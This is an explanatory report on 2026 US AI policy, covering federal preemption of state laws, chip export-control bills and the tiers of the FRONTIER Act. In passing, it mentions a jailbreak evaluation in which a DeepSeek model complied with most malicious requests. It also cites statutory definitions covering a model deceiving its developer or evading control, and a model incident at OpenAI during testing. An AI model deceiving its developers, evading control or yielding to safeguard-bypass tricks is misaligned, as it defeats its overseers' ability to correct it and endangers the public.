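A company might avoid the conflict by telling customers what adjustments it had made. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI* (2026) notes that state rules on transparency, risk or discrimination can arguably coexist with truthful disclosures. The FTC would want a prominent notice, because a line buried in the terms of service may not change what customers expect. If the adjustments are too complicated to explain, the FTC could also argue that the state law obstructs the purpose of federal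 law, though no court has tested that argument.

Two civil liberties groups objected to the substance of the draft. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026) urged the FTC to withdraw it because the agency cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced. It also warned that the FTC would violate the First Amendment by judging which AI answers are accurate enough. EPIC (2026) rejected the suggestion that a company might deceive consumers merely by obeying a state AI law. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) describes policy statements as normally the least binding form of agency guidance, so even a final statement would carry little legal weight.

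Even if a court accepted the theory, the ruling would probably have little effect on the frontier laws. California requires a large developer to publish its safety framework and report serious incidents, and a developer can do both without changing its model's answers.

xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026 over the state's 2024 Act, which covered companies that make or use AI for decisions such as mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring. The Justice Department asked to join the case on 24 April. PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026) called this the first time the federal government had directly joined a lawsuit against a state AI law.

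The Justice Department (2026) based its claim on the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. It objected that Colorado required companies to prevent unintended differences in outcomes by race or sex, yet exempted some discrimination intended to increase diversity. A judge could accept this argument without freeing developers from audits or safety plans, since those duties have nothing to do with race or sex.

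On 14 May, before any judge ruled, Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law that relies mainly on notices to the public. The new law drops mandatory bias audits and takes effect in January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). The lawsuits may have hastened the rewrite, but Colorado had already postponed the original Act once, before xAI sued. The rewrite did not satisfy the FTC, which argued in a July draft that the new version could still make AI companies liable for discrimination by their customers.

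Federal pressure can therefore lead a state to retreat without a court ruling. But one state's retreat does not protect companies from other states' laws, and Colorado's next legislature could restore what this one removed. An act of Congress could displace the laws of all 50 states at once, including laws they have not yet passed.

### What the patchwork costs

Differing state laws cause problems for companies that operate nationwide. According to Keith, Schruers gave the example at the December panel of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they may collect or keep to do so. States may also define the same AI product differently, so a company has to work out state by state whether the law covers its product.

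A company's compliance costs depend more on how many different laws it faces than on how many states have one. Suppose a small company sells hiring software in 20 states and a legal review costs $30,000 per law. If every state had a different law, the reviews would cost $600,000. If 15 states had the same law and the other five each had their own, the company would need six reviews, costing $180,000. States can therefore reduce the burden themselves by copying each other, as New York did when it adopted much of California's frontier AI law.

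Industry groups often cite the number of state AI bills. The figure they cite most often is 1,134 for 2025, but by the same count states had enacted only 131 of them, about one in nine. A bill that fails imposes no compliance costs, though companies may spend money lobbying against it.

The cost of having different laws is also separate from the cost of having strict ones. Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, cited a projection that Colorado's original Act would cost the state 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in economic output. That is an estimate of the cost of one strict law. A national law with the same requirements would eliminate the differences between states but spread the cost of strictness to all of them. If the projection were right, it would support a weaker law, whether state or federal.

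The argument about small firms is strongest for laws like Colorado's, which cover companies that use AI as well as those that build it. It is weak for the frontier laws, which place their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A federal law that overrode only the frontier laws would do almost nothing for a company that sells hiring software.

Opponents of preemption worry that it would block state laws without putting anything in their place. Under the ten-year moratorium, a state that discovered a dangerous flaw in a chatbot in 2027 might have had to wait until 2035 to enforce a new rule against it, unless Congress acted first. Companies would have had less reason to want Congress to act, since the moratorium would already have freed them from the state rules.

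Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a letter from a coalition of groups to Congress, argued for a limited period of preemption while Congress develops a lasting framework. A short pause is easier to defend than a ten-year one, but it gives the companies what they want before they have agreed to anything, and they could ask Congress to extend it when it runs out. If Congress passed preemption and federal duties for the companies together, nobody would have to rely on a promise of later action.

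### The estimate of $600 billion in savings

CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) claims that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, the largest figure in this debate. CCIA published it on 28 November, as members of Congress considered adding preemption to the defense bill. According to the trade publication CFO Dive, CCIA lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google. It therefore has an interest in the result, but the calculation itself has a much more serious problem.

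About $39 billion of the total comes from cheaper federal contracts. CCIA expects the government to spend $1.3 trillion on professional services over ten years. It assumes that AI makes the workers who use it 15 percent more productive and that preemption would increase adoption by 20 percent. Multiplying the two gives a gain of 3 percent, or $39 billion.

That calculation is correct only if an extra 20 percent of all workers start using AI. If half of them already use it and adoption rises by a fifth, to 60 percent, the gain is 1.5 percent and the saving falls to $19.5 billion. Contractors would also have to pass the whole saving on to the government, which CCIA expects competitive bidding to make them do.

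The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. CCIA starts with a Penn Wharton estimate that AI will raise productivity and gross domestic product (GDP) by 1.5 percent by 2035. That would add $659 billion to the economy that year, and the government would collect about $114 billion of it at the usual federal share of 17.3 percent. CCIA assumes smaller gains in the earlier years and adds up the revenue for the decade.

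CCIA credits preemption with the entire gain from AI by assuming that without preemption, AI would add nothing to GDP before 2036. But companies were already using AI while states passed these laws, and CCIA's estimate of contract savings relies on productivity gains that workers had already achieved. CCIA defends the assumption by predicting that conflicting state laws would slow adoption "to a crawl," but it offers no measurement of how much existing laws have slowed adoption.

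The result depends almost entirely on this assumption. The extra revenue would be about $112 billion if preemption accounted for a fifth of AI's contribution to GDP, and $28 billion if it accounted for a twentieth. Nobody has shown which share is right, and the calculation also leaves out any harm that the displaced state laws would have prevented.

CCIA's earlier estimate, from May 2025, was $269 billion. By November, CCIA had cut the contract savings from $65 billion to $39 billion because it assumed a smaller productivity gain. It had also raised the revenue figure from $204 billion to $561 billion by using a different economic growth forecast. These changes in method more than doubled the total in six months, so the estimate is too uncertain to guide a vote.

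Even a reliable estimate would not have solved the moratorium's procedural problem. The minimum wage increase had large budgetary effects, but the parliamentarian still considered them incidental to the policy.

### The privacy bills and the price of preemption

Congress had already failed twice to settle a similar dispute over privacy. In July 2022 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act 53 to 2. The bill would have given Americans national privacy rights and overridden most state privacy laws. California's leaders objected that it would weaken their state's protections and prevent California from strengthening them later. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker and a representative from San Francisco, shared their concern, and the bill never reached the House floor.

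Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Washington Republican who chaired the House committee, tried again in April 2024 with the American Privacy Rights Act. California's privacy regulator again opposed the loss of state authority, while business groups complained that the bill preempted too little. The two sides also fought over whether individuals could sue companies. House Republican leaders opposed the bill, and the committee canceled a markup that June.

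These bills also failed for reasons other than preemption. Cantwell objected to the 2022 bill's enforcement provisions, and civil rights groups turned against the 2024 bill after its sponsors removed protections against discrimination. But preemption made these disputes harder to settle. A state that must give up its own law will examine every weakness in the federal replacement, because it cannot fix those weaknesses afterwards. States also kept passing privacy laws while Congress argued, as they are now doing with AI laws, so more members had a law at home to defend.

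Preemption is the industry's main demand because only Congress can fully provide it. A developer can write a safety plan or hire an auditor without a new law, but it cannot exempt itself from Illinois law. Without a federal law, it has to fight the states one at a time and will sometimes lose. The trade group CCIA opposed a broad AI bill in Connecticut and then asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it, according to Broadband Breakfast, but he signed it.

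Some in the industry would accept federal duties in exchange for a block on state laws. Liz O'Bagy of the trade group TechNet, writing in Colorado Politics' *Trump AI framework puts ball in Congress's court*, supported stronger expectations for testing and security planning by developers of the most advanced models, and wanted companies to document how they train and monitor their systems. Some states already impose similar duties, so a bargain looks possible in theory.

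Companies would be free of state rules as soon as preemption took effect, but the public would have to wait for a federal agency to hire staff, write standards and enforce them. A later administration could neglect that work, and states with stricter laws would by then have given up the power to step in.

Hung (2026) discusses several ways to share authority between Congress and the states, including waivers and conditional preemption. Congress could, for example, suspend a state's audit requirement only after federal audits had begun and restore it if they stopped, so companies would face one audit rule at a time.

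## The bills to restrict chip sales to China

Opponents of federal safety rules have argued since Altman's 2023 testimony that such rules would let China move ahead. In 2026 Congress considered bills that would instead slow Chinese developers by limiting the chips and chipmaking machines they can buy. By 4 December, three of those bills were much closer to becoming law than any bill on the safety of frontier models.

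### Would safety rules cost the United States its lead?

The China argument against regulation depends on four claims: safety rules slow American developers, their lead over China is short, Chinese developers face no similar delay, and losing the lead would do more harm than the rules prevent. If any of them is false for a particular rule, competition with China is a poor reason to reject that rule.

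A duty to publish a safety plan or report an incident hardly slows developers. A government check before release does slow them, and how much depends on whether they can keep working during the check. Suppose American developers lead by four months and release three models a year, and each model needs a 30-day check. If developers can keep training the next model during the check, each release comes a month late. The lead in released models falls from four months to three and stays there, because the delays don't accumulate. If developers had to stop all work during each check, they would lose three months a year. Their lead would shrink to one month after a year and disappear after 16 months.

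The example assumes that Chinese developers lose no time. In practice, some of them learn from American models after release, so a later release would also delay them a little.

Four months is near the short end of the measured gap. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Even the check that halts all work would take 28 months to use up a seven-month lead.

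In October 2025, Epoch also estimated that open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by about three months on average. That December, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave a range of four to eight months for a similar comparison. Neither figure measures the gap between the United States and China. Many leading open-weight models are Chinese, but American companies also publish open-weight models, and Chinese companies keep some of their models closed.

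In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the US Commerce Department, evaluated three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek against four American ones. The best American model did better on almost every test. The difference was largest in software engineering and cyber, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than DeepSeek's best model. This is useful evidence about one developer, though it comes from a department that also promotes American technology abroad.

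All these measurements are roughly a year old, and developers have since replaced the models they tested. Regular official measurement would help Congress more than further speeches about the AI race. In August 2026 two senators introduced a package of four bills whose aims include tracking China's AI capabilities, according to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026).

China also regulates its AI developers. Since August 2023, companies offering the Chinese public generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content. Rules on AI services that imitate people took effect in July 2026, and the South China Morning Post reported beforehand that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable some of their humanlike agents.

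These rules can delay a product. But the 2023 rules exempt models that a company does not offer to the public, so they let training continue, like one of the checks in the example. An American law that stopped development during a review would therefore be stricter than China's main rules, while one that only delayed release might not be. China's rules also focus on political content and social harm rather than catastrophic risk.

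A shortage of computing power probably holds Chinese developers back more than regulation does. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge partly to using less computation in training. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, announced a bill on chip exports that month and credited America's lead largely to its "dominance of global compute power" (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2025). If he is right, selling China a large number of chips could shorten that lead more than a 30-day review would.

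It is harder to test the claim that losing the lead would be worse than the harm a rule prevents, because nobody can reliably estimate either. Still, a rule that cut the lead from four months to three would leave the United States ahead. Some safety duties also protect the lead. A developer that has to secure its model against theft, as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required, is less likely to lose it to a Chinese competitor. The race argument is therefore a strong objection to an open-ended halt to development, but a weak one to most of the duties Congress is considering.

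### The GAIN AI Act and the decision to sell H200 chips

Congress had tried to restrict chip sales a year earlier. The GAIN AI Act would have required American chipmakers to serve US customers before selling advanced AI chips to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored it. It passed the Senate in October 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final defense bill that December, as Mondaq's *Congress Moves Forward With AI Measures In Key Defense Legislation* (2025) reported.

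Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, led the lobbying against GAIN AI with the White House's support, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Banks later said that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill.

Also in December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips but still powerful enough to train large models. Under a Commerce Department rule issued in January 2026, officials would review each license application individually instead of presuming they should deny it. The conditions included outside review and limits tied to sales to American customers, and the government would collect a 25 percent fee. According to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026), the administration defended the policy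 by arguing that strict terms could protect security without giving up the market to Chinese chipmakers.

Few people outside the government knew how many chips it had approved for sale to China until 19 November 2026, when Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the licensing records. Companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million chips, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) gives the number approved between December and May as 879,868, or about 26 percent.

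The approvals covered Nvidia's H200 and a chip from its competitor AMD. They included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31 percent of the approved chips.

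These are large numbers for AI training. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, as in the earlier example, Alibaba's 75,000 chips would need about 39 days to reach 10^26 operations, the usual American threshold for a frontier model.

But hardly any of the chips reached China. Lau and colleagues reported that none had shipped by May, and a Commerce official told Mast's committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China. The records are therefore better evidence of what the administration was willing to permit than of what Chinese developers received. Congress still had good reason to act, since an unused license can still lead to a shipment.

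### What the four bills would do

Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act the same month the administration approved H200 sales. As introduced, the bill would have canceled existing licenses to sell advanced AI chips to China and several other countries, and blocked new ones until two weeks after the administration sent Congress a strategy on chip exports. After that, the Commerce Department would have had to notify two congressional committees at least 30 days before approving a license. The department would also have had to certify that the buyer would not help China's military, that American customers could still get enough chips, and that the sale would not reduce America's advantage in total computing power.

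The *AI OVERWATCH Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) had several technical tests for which chips it covered. A data center chip could qualify because of its processing power or how fast it moved data to and from memory. Using both tests makes it harder for a chipmaker to get around the law by designing a chip with less processing power and faster memory.

FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, compared this process to the one Congress has used for arms sales since 1976. The power would be weak, because Congress could block a sale only by enacting a joint resolution, which the president can veto. In 2019 Trump vetoed three resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override him. A president whose own department had approved a chip license would probably veto a resolution against it too.

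The bill still divided Republicans. The activist Laura Loomer said it gave "veto power to Congress," and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, endorsed a post accusing the bill of limiting Trump's authority. Mast dismissed the criticism as Nvidia's talking points. His committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026).

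The version in the defense bill is stricter. Eastland reports that it aims to block sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwells for at least 18 months, without waiting for Congress to object to each license. Lau and colleagues had described an earlier revision as a permanent ban. The defense bill's version is also narrower, because a ban at the Blackwell level would not by itself cover the H200, the chip whose approval prompted the bill. The ban would put into law a limit that Trump has said he supports, which gives him less reason to fight it.

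OVERWATCH also tries to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they cannot buy. A Chinese developer could use an American chip in a Malaysian data center over the internet without the chip entering China. The main export law does not explicitly cover this kind of access, according to *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Senator Dave McCormick's office. In November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring licenses for some shipments to overseas data centers that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. A later administration could undo this requirement more easily than an act of Congress.

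The Chip Security Act aims to curb smuggling by directing the Commerce Department to require that advanced chips sent abroad come with location tracking or some other way to monitor where they are. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes two stages in the bill. Location checks would start within 180 days. Officials would then study stronger measures, such as tamper protection or the ability to slow a chip down, and could require them within two years.

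One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies to a trusted server. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can't be more than about 1,000 kilometers away. This method can show that a chip is near a server in Singapore, but a slow answer may just mean a bad connection.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March. Industry groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, asked congressional leaders in September to keep the act out of the defense bill. They argued that foreign customers would distrust American technology if it even appeared to be under more government control, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Roll Call also cites an Axios report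 that Anthropic did not join the industry's lobbying against the export bills.

Foreign customers might well worry about a chip that Washington could slow down remotely. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to use its software for locating chips, which seems to weaken the industry's claim that tracking might be technically impossible. But software that works when honest customers cooperate may not catch smugglers, which is the main purpose of tracking.

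The MATCH Act would stop sales to China of certain chipmaking tools that Chinese companies can't easily replace, above all the lithography machines that print tiny circuits on silicon. It also names five Chinese companies, including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, that would face wider restrictions. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) explains that the bill names companies because a company can now buy equipment for an older factory and later move it to a more advanced one.

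The most important of these machines come from Dutch and Japanese companies, so the bill would give allied governments 150 days to adopt similar restrictions. If they refused, the United States would apply its own rules to foreign-made machines that contain American technology. MATCH is also partly about fairness to American toolmakers. Ricketts, one of the bill's sponsors, argued that they already face stricter limits than their foreign competitors, according to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*.

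The Dutch government objected on behalf of ASML, which expects about 20 percent of its revenue this year to come from China. The American industry groups also opposed the bill, and its sponsors have made concessions. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*, an amendment dropped a blanket ban on cryogenic etch tools, which carve features into very cold silicon. The latest version also lets companies service restricted machines already in China if they get American permission, instead of banning the service outright.

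The BLADE Act deals with the copying of AI models rather than chip sales. In a practice called distillation, a developer sends huge numbers of questions to another company's model and trains its own model on the answers. A foreign developer can do this through networks of fake accounts, without obtaining any restricted chips. Senators Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, and Bill Hagerty, a Tennessee Republican, introduced the bill in August with Tim Scott of South Carolina, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, and Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat, according to *Senators Kim and Hagerty Lead Colleagues in Introducing Bill* (Office of Senator Andy Kim, 2026).

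Under BLADE, the Commerce Department would identify foreign attackers, put them on a public list and punish them with export controls and sanctions. Developers of closed models could share information with the department confidentially, according to PolicyRisk's *BLADE Act*. Attacks will be hard to tell from heavy ordinary use, since a large business customer also sends millions of questions. Because sharing is voluntary, a developer that doesn't want to admit to an attack can choose not to report it.

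### How three of the bills reached the final defense bill

By September, Senate Republicans had agreed to put OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH in a large amendment to the defense bill for fiscal 2027. The version the House passed contained nothing comparable, so the bills could easily have been dropped, as GAIN AI was, when negotiators from the two chambers settled on a common text. Nvidia and AMD asked the administration to press Congress to remove or soften the bills, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*.

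Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, promised to work to keep the restrictions in the final text, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Speaker Johnson also supported adding chip restrictions.

Two of these bills had passed a House committee almost unanimously months before the scandal, so it did not create the majority for them. But the scandal probably made it harder for Nvidia and the White House to remove the bills in private, as they had removed GAIN AI. The White House had also begun to negotiate over the text, adding provisions on overseas data centers to OVERWATCH and giving technical advice on MATCH, but it had not endorsed the bills by early November.

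Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the three bills needed, agreed on 3 December to include them in the defense package. Eastland reported that the final package could appear within days. Both chambers still have to pass it and the president has to sign it, but defense bills rarely fail. In November members circulated BLADE and other measures for the defense bill, but Eastland does not name BLADE among those the negotiators accepted.

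### Why export controls are easier to pass than safety rules

A member of Congress can consistently oppose domestic safety rules and support export controls, because both positions follow from wanting American developers to stay ahead. Johnson, who had warned against rushing AI legislation, was ready to restrict chip sales in a bill that had to pass by the end of the year.

Export controls also avoid several of the disputes that have stopped other AI bills. States do not run their own export policies, so Congress does not have to decide which state laws to displace. The bills need approval from only a few committees, while eight could have claimed jurisdiction over the Great American AI Act, and they fit naturally in a defense bill. Most of the cost falls on a few companies that sell chips and machines, and start-ups would not have to pay for audits.

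AI developers may even benefit from the restrictions. FDD Action argued that American firms should not have to wait for chips behind customers in China. The argument also appeals to small companies, which are less able than Google or Microsoft to secure large orders. The immediate benefit would be small, however, because banning H200 sales to China would free very few chips for other customers. Those sales brought in less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

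Nvidia and AMD reply that broad restrictions would encourage China to develop its own AI chips faster. In their view, a Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from a domestic supplier such as Huawei. Huawei then earns money to spend on better chips, and Chinese programmers learn to write software for Huawei's chips. Once that happens, lifting the ban may not bring the customers back.

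The argument for selling American chips to China has a weak point, which is the assumption that China would slow its own chip program if it could buy them. OVERWATCH, as introduced, would have ordered the director of national intelligence to determine whether it would. The low sales of the H200 suggest that permission alone does not keep China dependent on Nvidia. But they may also reflect the license conditions and the 25 percent fee, so they do not prove that China would refuse chips offered on better terms.

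Both sides could be right about different years. Controls might leave Chinese developers short of computing power until, say, 2029, but then leave China with a stronger chip industry than it would otherwise have had. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the next few years matter. A ban on chip sales alone would increase demand for Chinese-made chips and leave China's chipmakers with access to the machines they need to meet it. MATCH could improve the tradeoff by restricting those machines.

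Lost sales to China affect some companies more than others. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months that ended in October, and it has told investors to expect nothing from China. ASML has more to lose for its size, with a fifth of its revenue at stake, but as a Dutch company it has little electoral influence over Congress. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, called the plan to use the defense bill a new escalation in the rivalry. China could respond by restricting exports that American companies need.

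None of the four bills would make an American model safer, which is a large part of their appeal to opponents of domestic rules. But they could make safety rules easier to defend by lengthening the American lead over China. If export controls extended that lead from four months to seven, a one-month delay before release would use up a seventh of it instead of a quarter.

### Chinese models that American law may not reach

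Neither export controls nor a domestic safety law deals fully with foreign open-weight models. If Congress required every frontier developer to pass an audit before releasing a model, a Chinese developer with no office or customers in the United States could still publish its model online without one. Americans could download it within hours, and no court order would remove the copies from their computers.

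Congress could still regulate the companies that bring a foreign model to most users. It could require American cloud providers to check the model before hosting it, or impose legal obligations on American businesses that build products with it. It could also bar federal agencies from using it. These measures would reach ordinary customers but not a skilled criminal who runs the model on his own machines.

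The Center for AI Standards and Innovation found evidence of this danger in its September 2025 evaluation. When it used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

Opponents of domestic rules conclude that restraining American companies achieves little if a similar Chinese model will soon be free to download. But if Chinese models are seven months behind, a rule that kept a dangerous ability out of American products would give hospitals, banks and software companies about seven months to prepare for it, which is long enough to find and fix many cybersecurity weaknesses. This benefit is temporary, and it would shrink if the American lead narrowed.

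### An agreement with China

If both governments imposed similar checks, American developers would lose little ground to Chinese ones by accepting them. That would remove the main premise of the race argument without requiring either country to trust its developers' good intentions.

The two governments have taken a small step in that direction. After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue," Axios reported. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day Mast released the licensing records.

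An incident channel could stop one country from mistaking a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack, but it does not oblige anyone to test a model or delay a release. An agreement that did would require each side to check that the other was complying, and software is much easier to hide than missiles. Large training runs are easier to detect because they need many thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. The location tracking in the Chip Security Act might one day help verify compliance, but only for American chips, and China has little reason to accept monitoring designed to keep those chips away from it.

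The export bills would also limit what an American president can offer China in negotiations. Warren argued during Xi's visit that Congress should set chip policy by law instead of leaving it to talks with China. A statutory ban would prevent Trump from trading advanced chips for a promise to buy soybeans. For at least 18 months, it would also prevent him from offering them in exchange for Chinese safety rules that American inspectors could verify, unless Congress changed the law.

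## The FRONTIER Act

Export controls restrict what Chinese developers can buy but place no safety duties on American developers. The most comprehensive attempt to create such duties is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. It would exempt nearly all small firms, let developers release models without waiting for official approval, and send licensed inspectors into the largest companies.

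### The June draft and the revolt against it

The bill began as part of the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan published on 4 June. Much like the state laws, the draft placed its safety duties on companies that had trained a frontier model and had more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), these companies would have had to publish a safety plan and hire licensed auditors every six months. In return, the draft would have barred states from regulating AI development for three years. The transparency and audit duties would have expired at the same time unless Congress renewed them.

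Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO were among the groups that immediately objected to the block, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, which covers far more than catastrophic risk. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office listed the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as laws the draft would "federalize." Saxena reported that her office also named a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. State legislators concerned about copyright could therefore have lost a law that mattered to them in exchange for federal rules about biological weapons.

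House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Its co-chairs, who include Ted Lieu of California, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue." Lieu's opposition mattered because he and Obernolte had co-led the House's bipartisan AI task force. A safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

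Technology trade groups were split on the draft. The Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council backed it, but NetChoice complained in the Washington Examiner article *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the audits could put trade secrets at risk.

Trahan said on 9 June that she was open to changes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026). Seven weeks after the draft, she and Obernolte introduced a bill that limited the preemption to subjects connected with catastrophic risk, and Public Knowledge then endorsed it, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The bill also replaced the revenue test with tiers and dropped the expiry date.

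Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill, which was introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited the breach in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and the bill "not perfect." Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that a month later Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models and hold a markup in September. By 17 September, Obernolte was hoping for a hearing in November instead.

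The draft protected employees who report wrongdoing, but the sponsors left those protections out of the FRONTIER Act when they split the draft into separate bills. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers would have no way to report a violation. That is slightly too strong, because the bill lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident in confidence. But an employee who notices that a company is ignoring its own safety plan has no incident to report, and nothing in the bill stops the company from firing her. Obernolte's separate whistleblower bill has been waiting in another committee since May 2025.

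### What the bill treats as a catastrophe

U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the usual threshold of 10^26 operations for a frontier model and counts later fine-tuning toward it.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving someone help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available; committing, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

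The "single incident" requirement excludes many harms. If criminals used a model to steal $10,000 each from 200,000 people in separate frauds, the losses would reach $2 billion without counting as a catastrophe. Even a large fall in share prices wouldn't count, because the bill doesn't treat lost equity value as property damage. These limits keep the bill to a subject on which federal action has wide support, and leave most of the harms that voters encounter in daily life to other laws.

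The duty to report incidents is broader. A developer would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about a "critical safety incident," even if nobody has died. Such incidents include loss of control of a frontier model, theft of its parameters, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

This duty would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act might not have, because it covers only systems offered to outsiders and excludes incidents during structured testing. OpenAI had not released the model involved, and the breach began in a test. The FRONTIER Act excludes a test only if it is designed to make a model deceive its developer. It also covers models that a company merely uses in commerce, although a company might argue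 that an internal test is not commercial use.

### The three tiers

Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new frontier model by the day of its release. The report must cover the model's intended uses, its restrictions and the results of any assessment of catastrophic risk. Developers must also report critical safety incidents.

A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. It must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has followed the framework. It must send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months. It must also register with the department, name its main owners and pay a fee.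 Registration differs from the license that Altman proposed in 2023 because the bill gives officials no grounds to reject a complete application.

Very large frontier developers are those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. They also need an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body federally licensed to judge whether their safety measures are good enough.

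The yearly audit, like the one in Illinois, checks only whether a developer has kept its promises. If a developer promised to test each model for biological dangers for one day, the auditor would check that it did, but an IVO would have to decide whether one day was enough.

Unlike California, the federal government would also set minimum requirements for the framework. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write them. If the requirements were specific, a company could no longer satisfy the law by promising very little.

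Applying the tiers to four invented companies, with revenue and spending counted over 36 months, shows whom the bill reaches.

| Company | Tier | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Alder: largest model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations | None | None |
| Birch: above 10^26 operations, $20 million revenue, $1.5 billion AI spending | Frontier developer | Report on each new model, incident reports |
| Cedar: above 10^26 operations, $200 million revenue, $2 billion AI spending | Large | Birch's duties, plus a safety framework, yearly audit, registration and reports on internal use |
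| Elm: above 10^26 operations, $40 billion revenue, $60 billion AI spending | Very large | Cedar's duties, plus an IVO assessment at least every six months |

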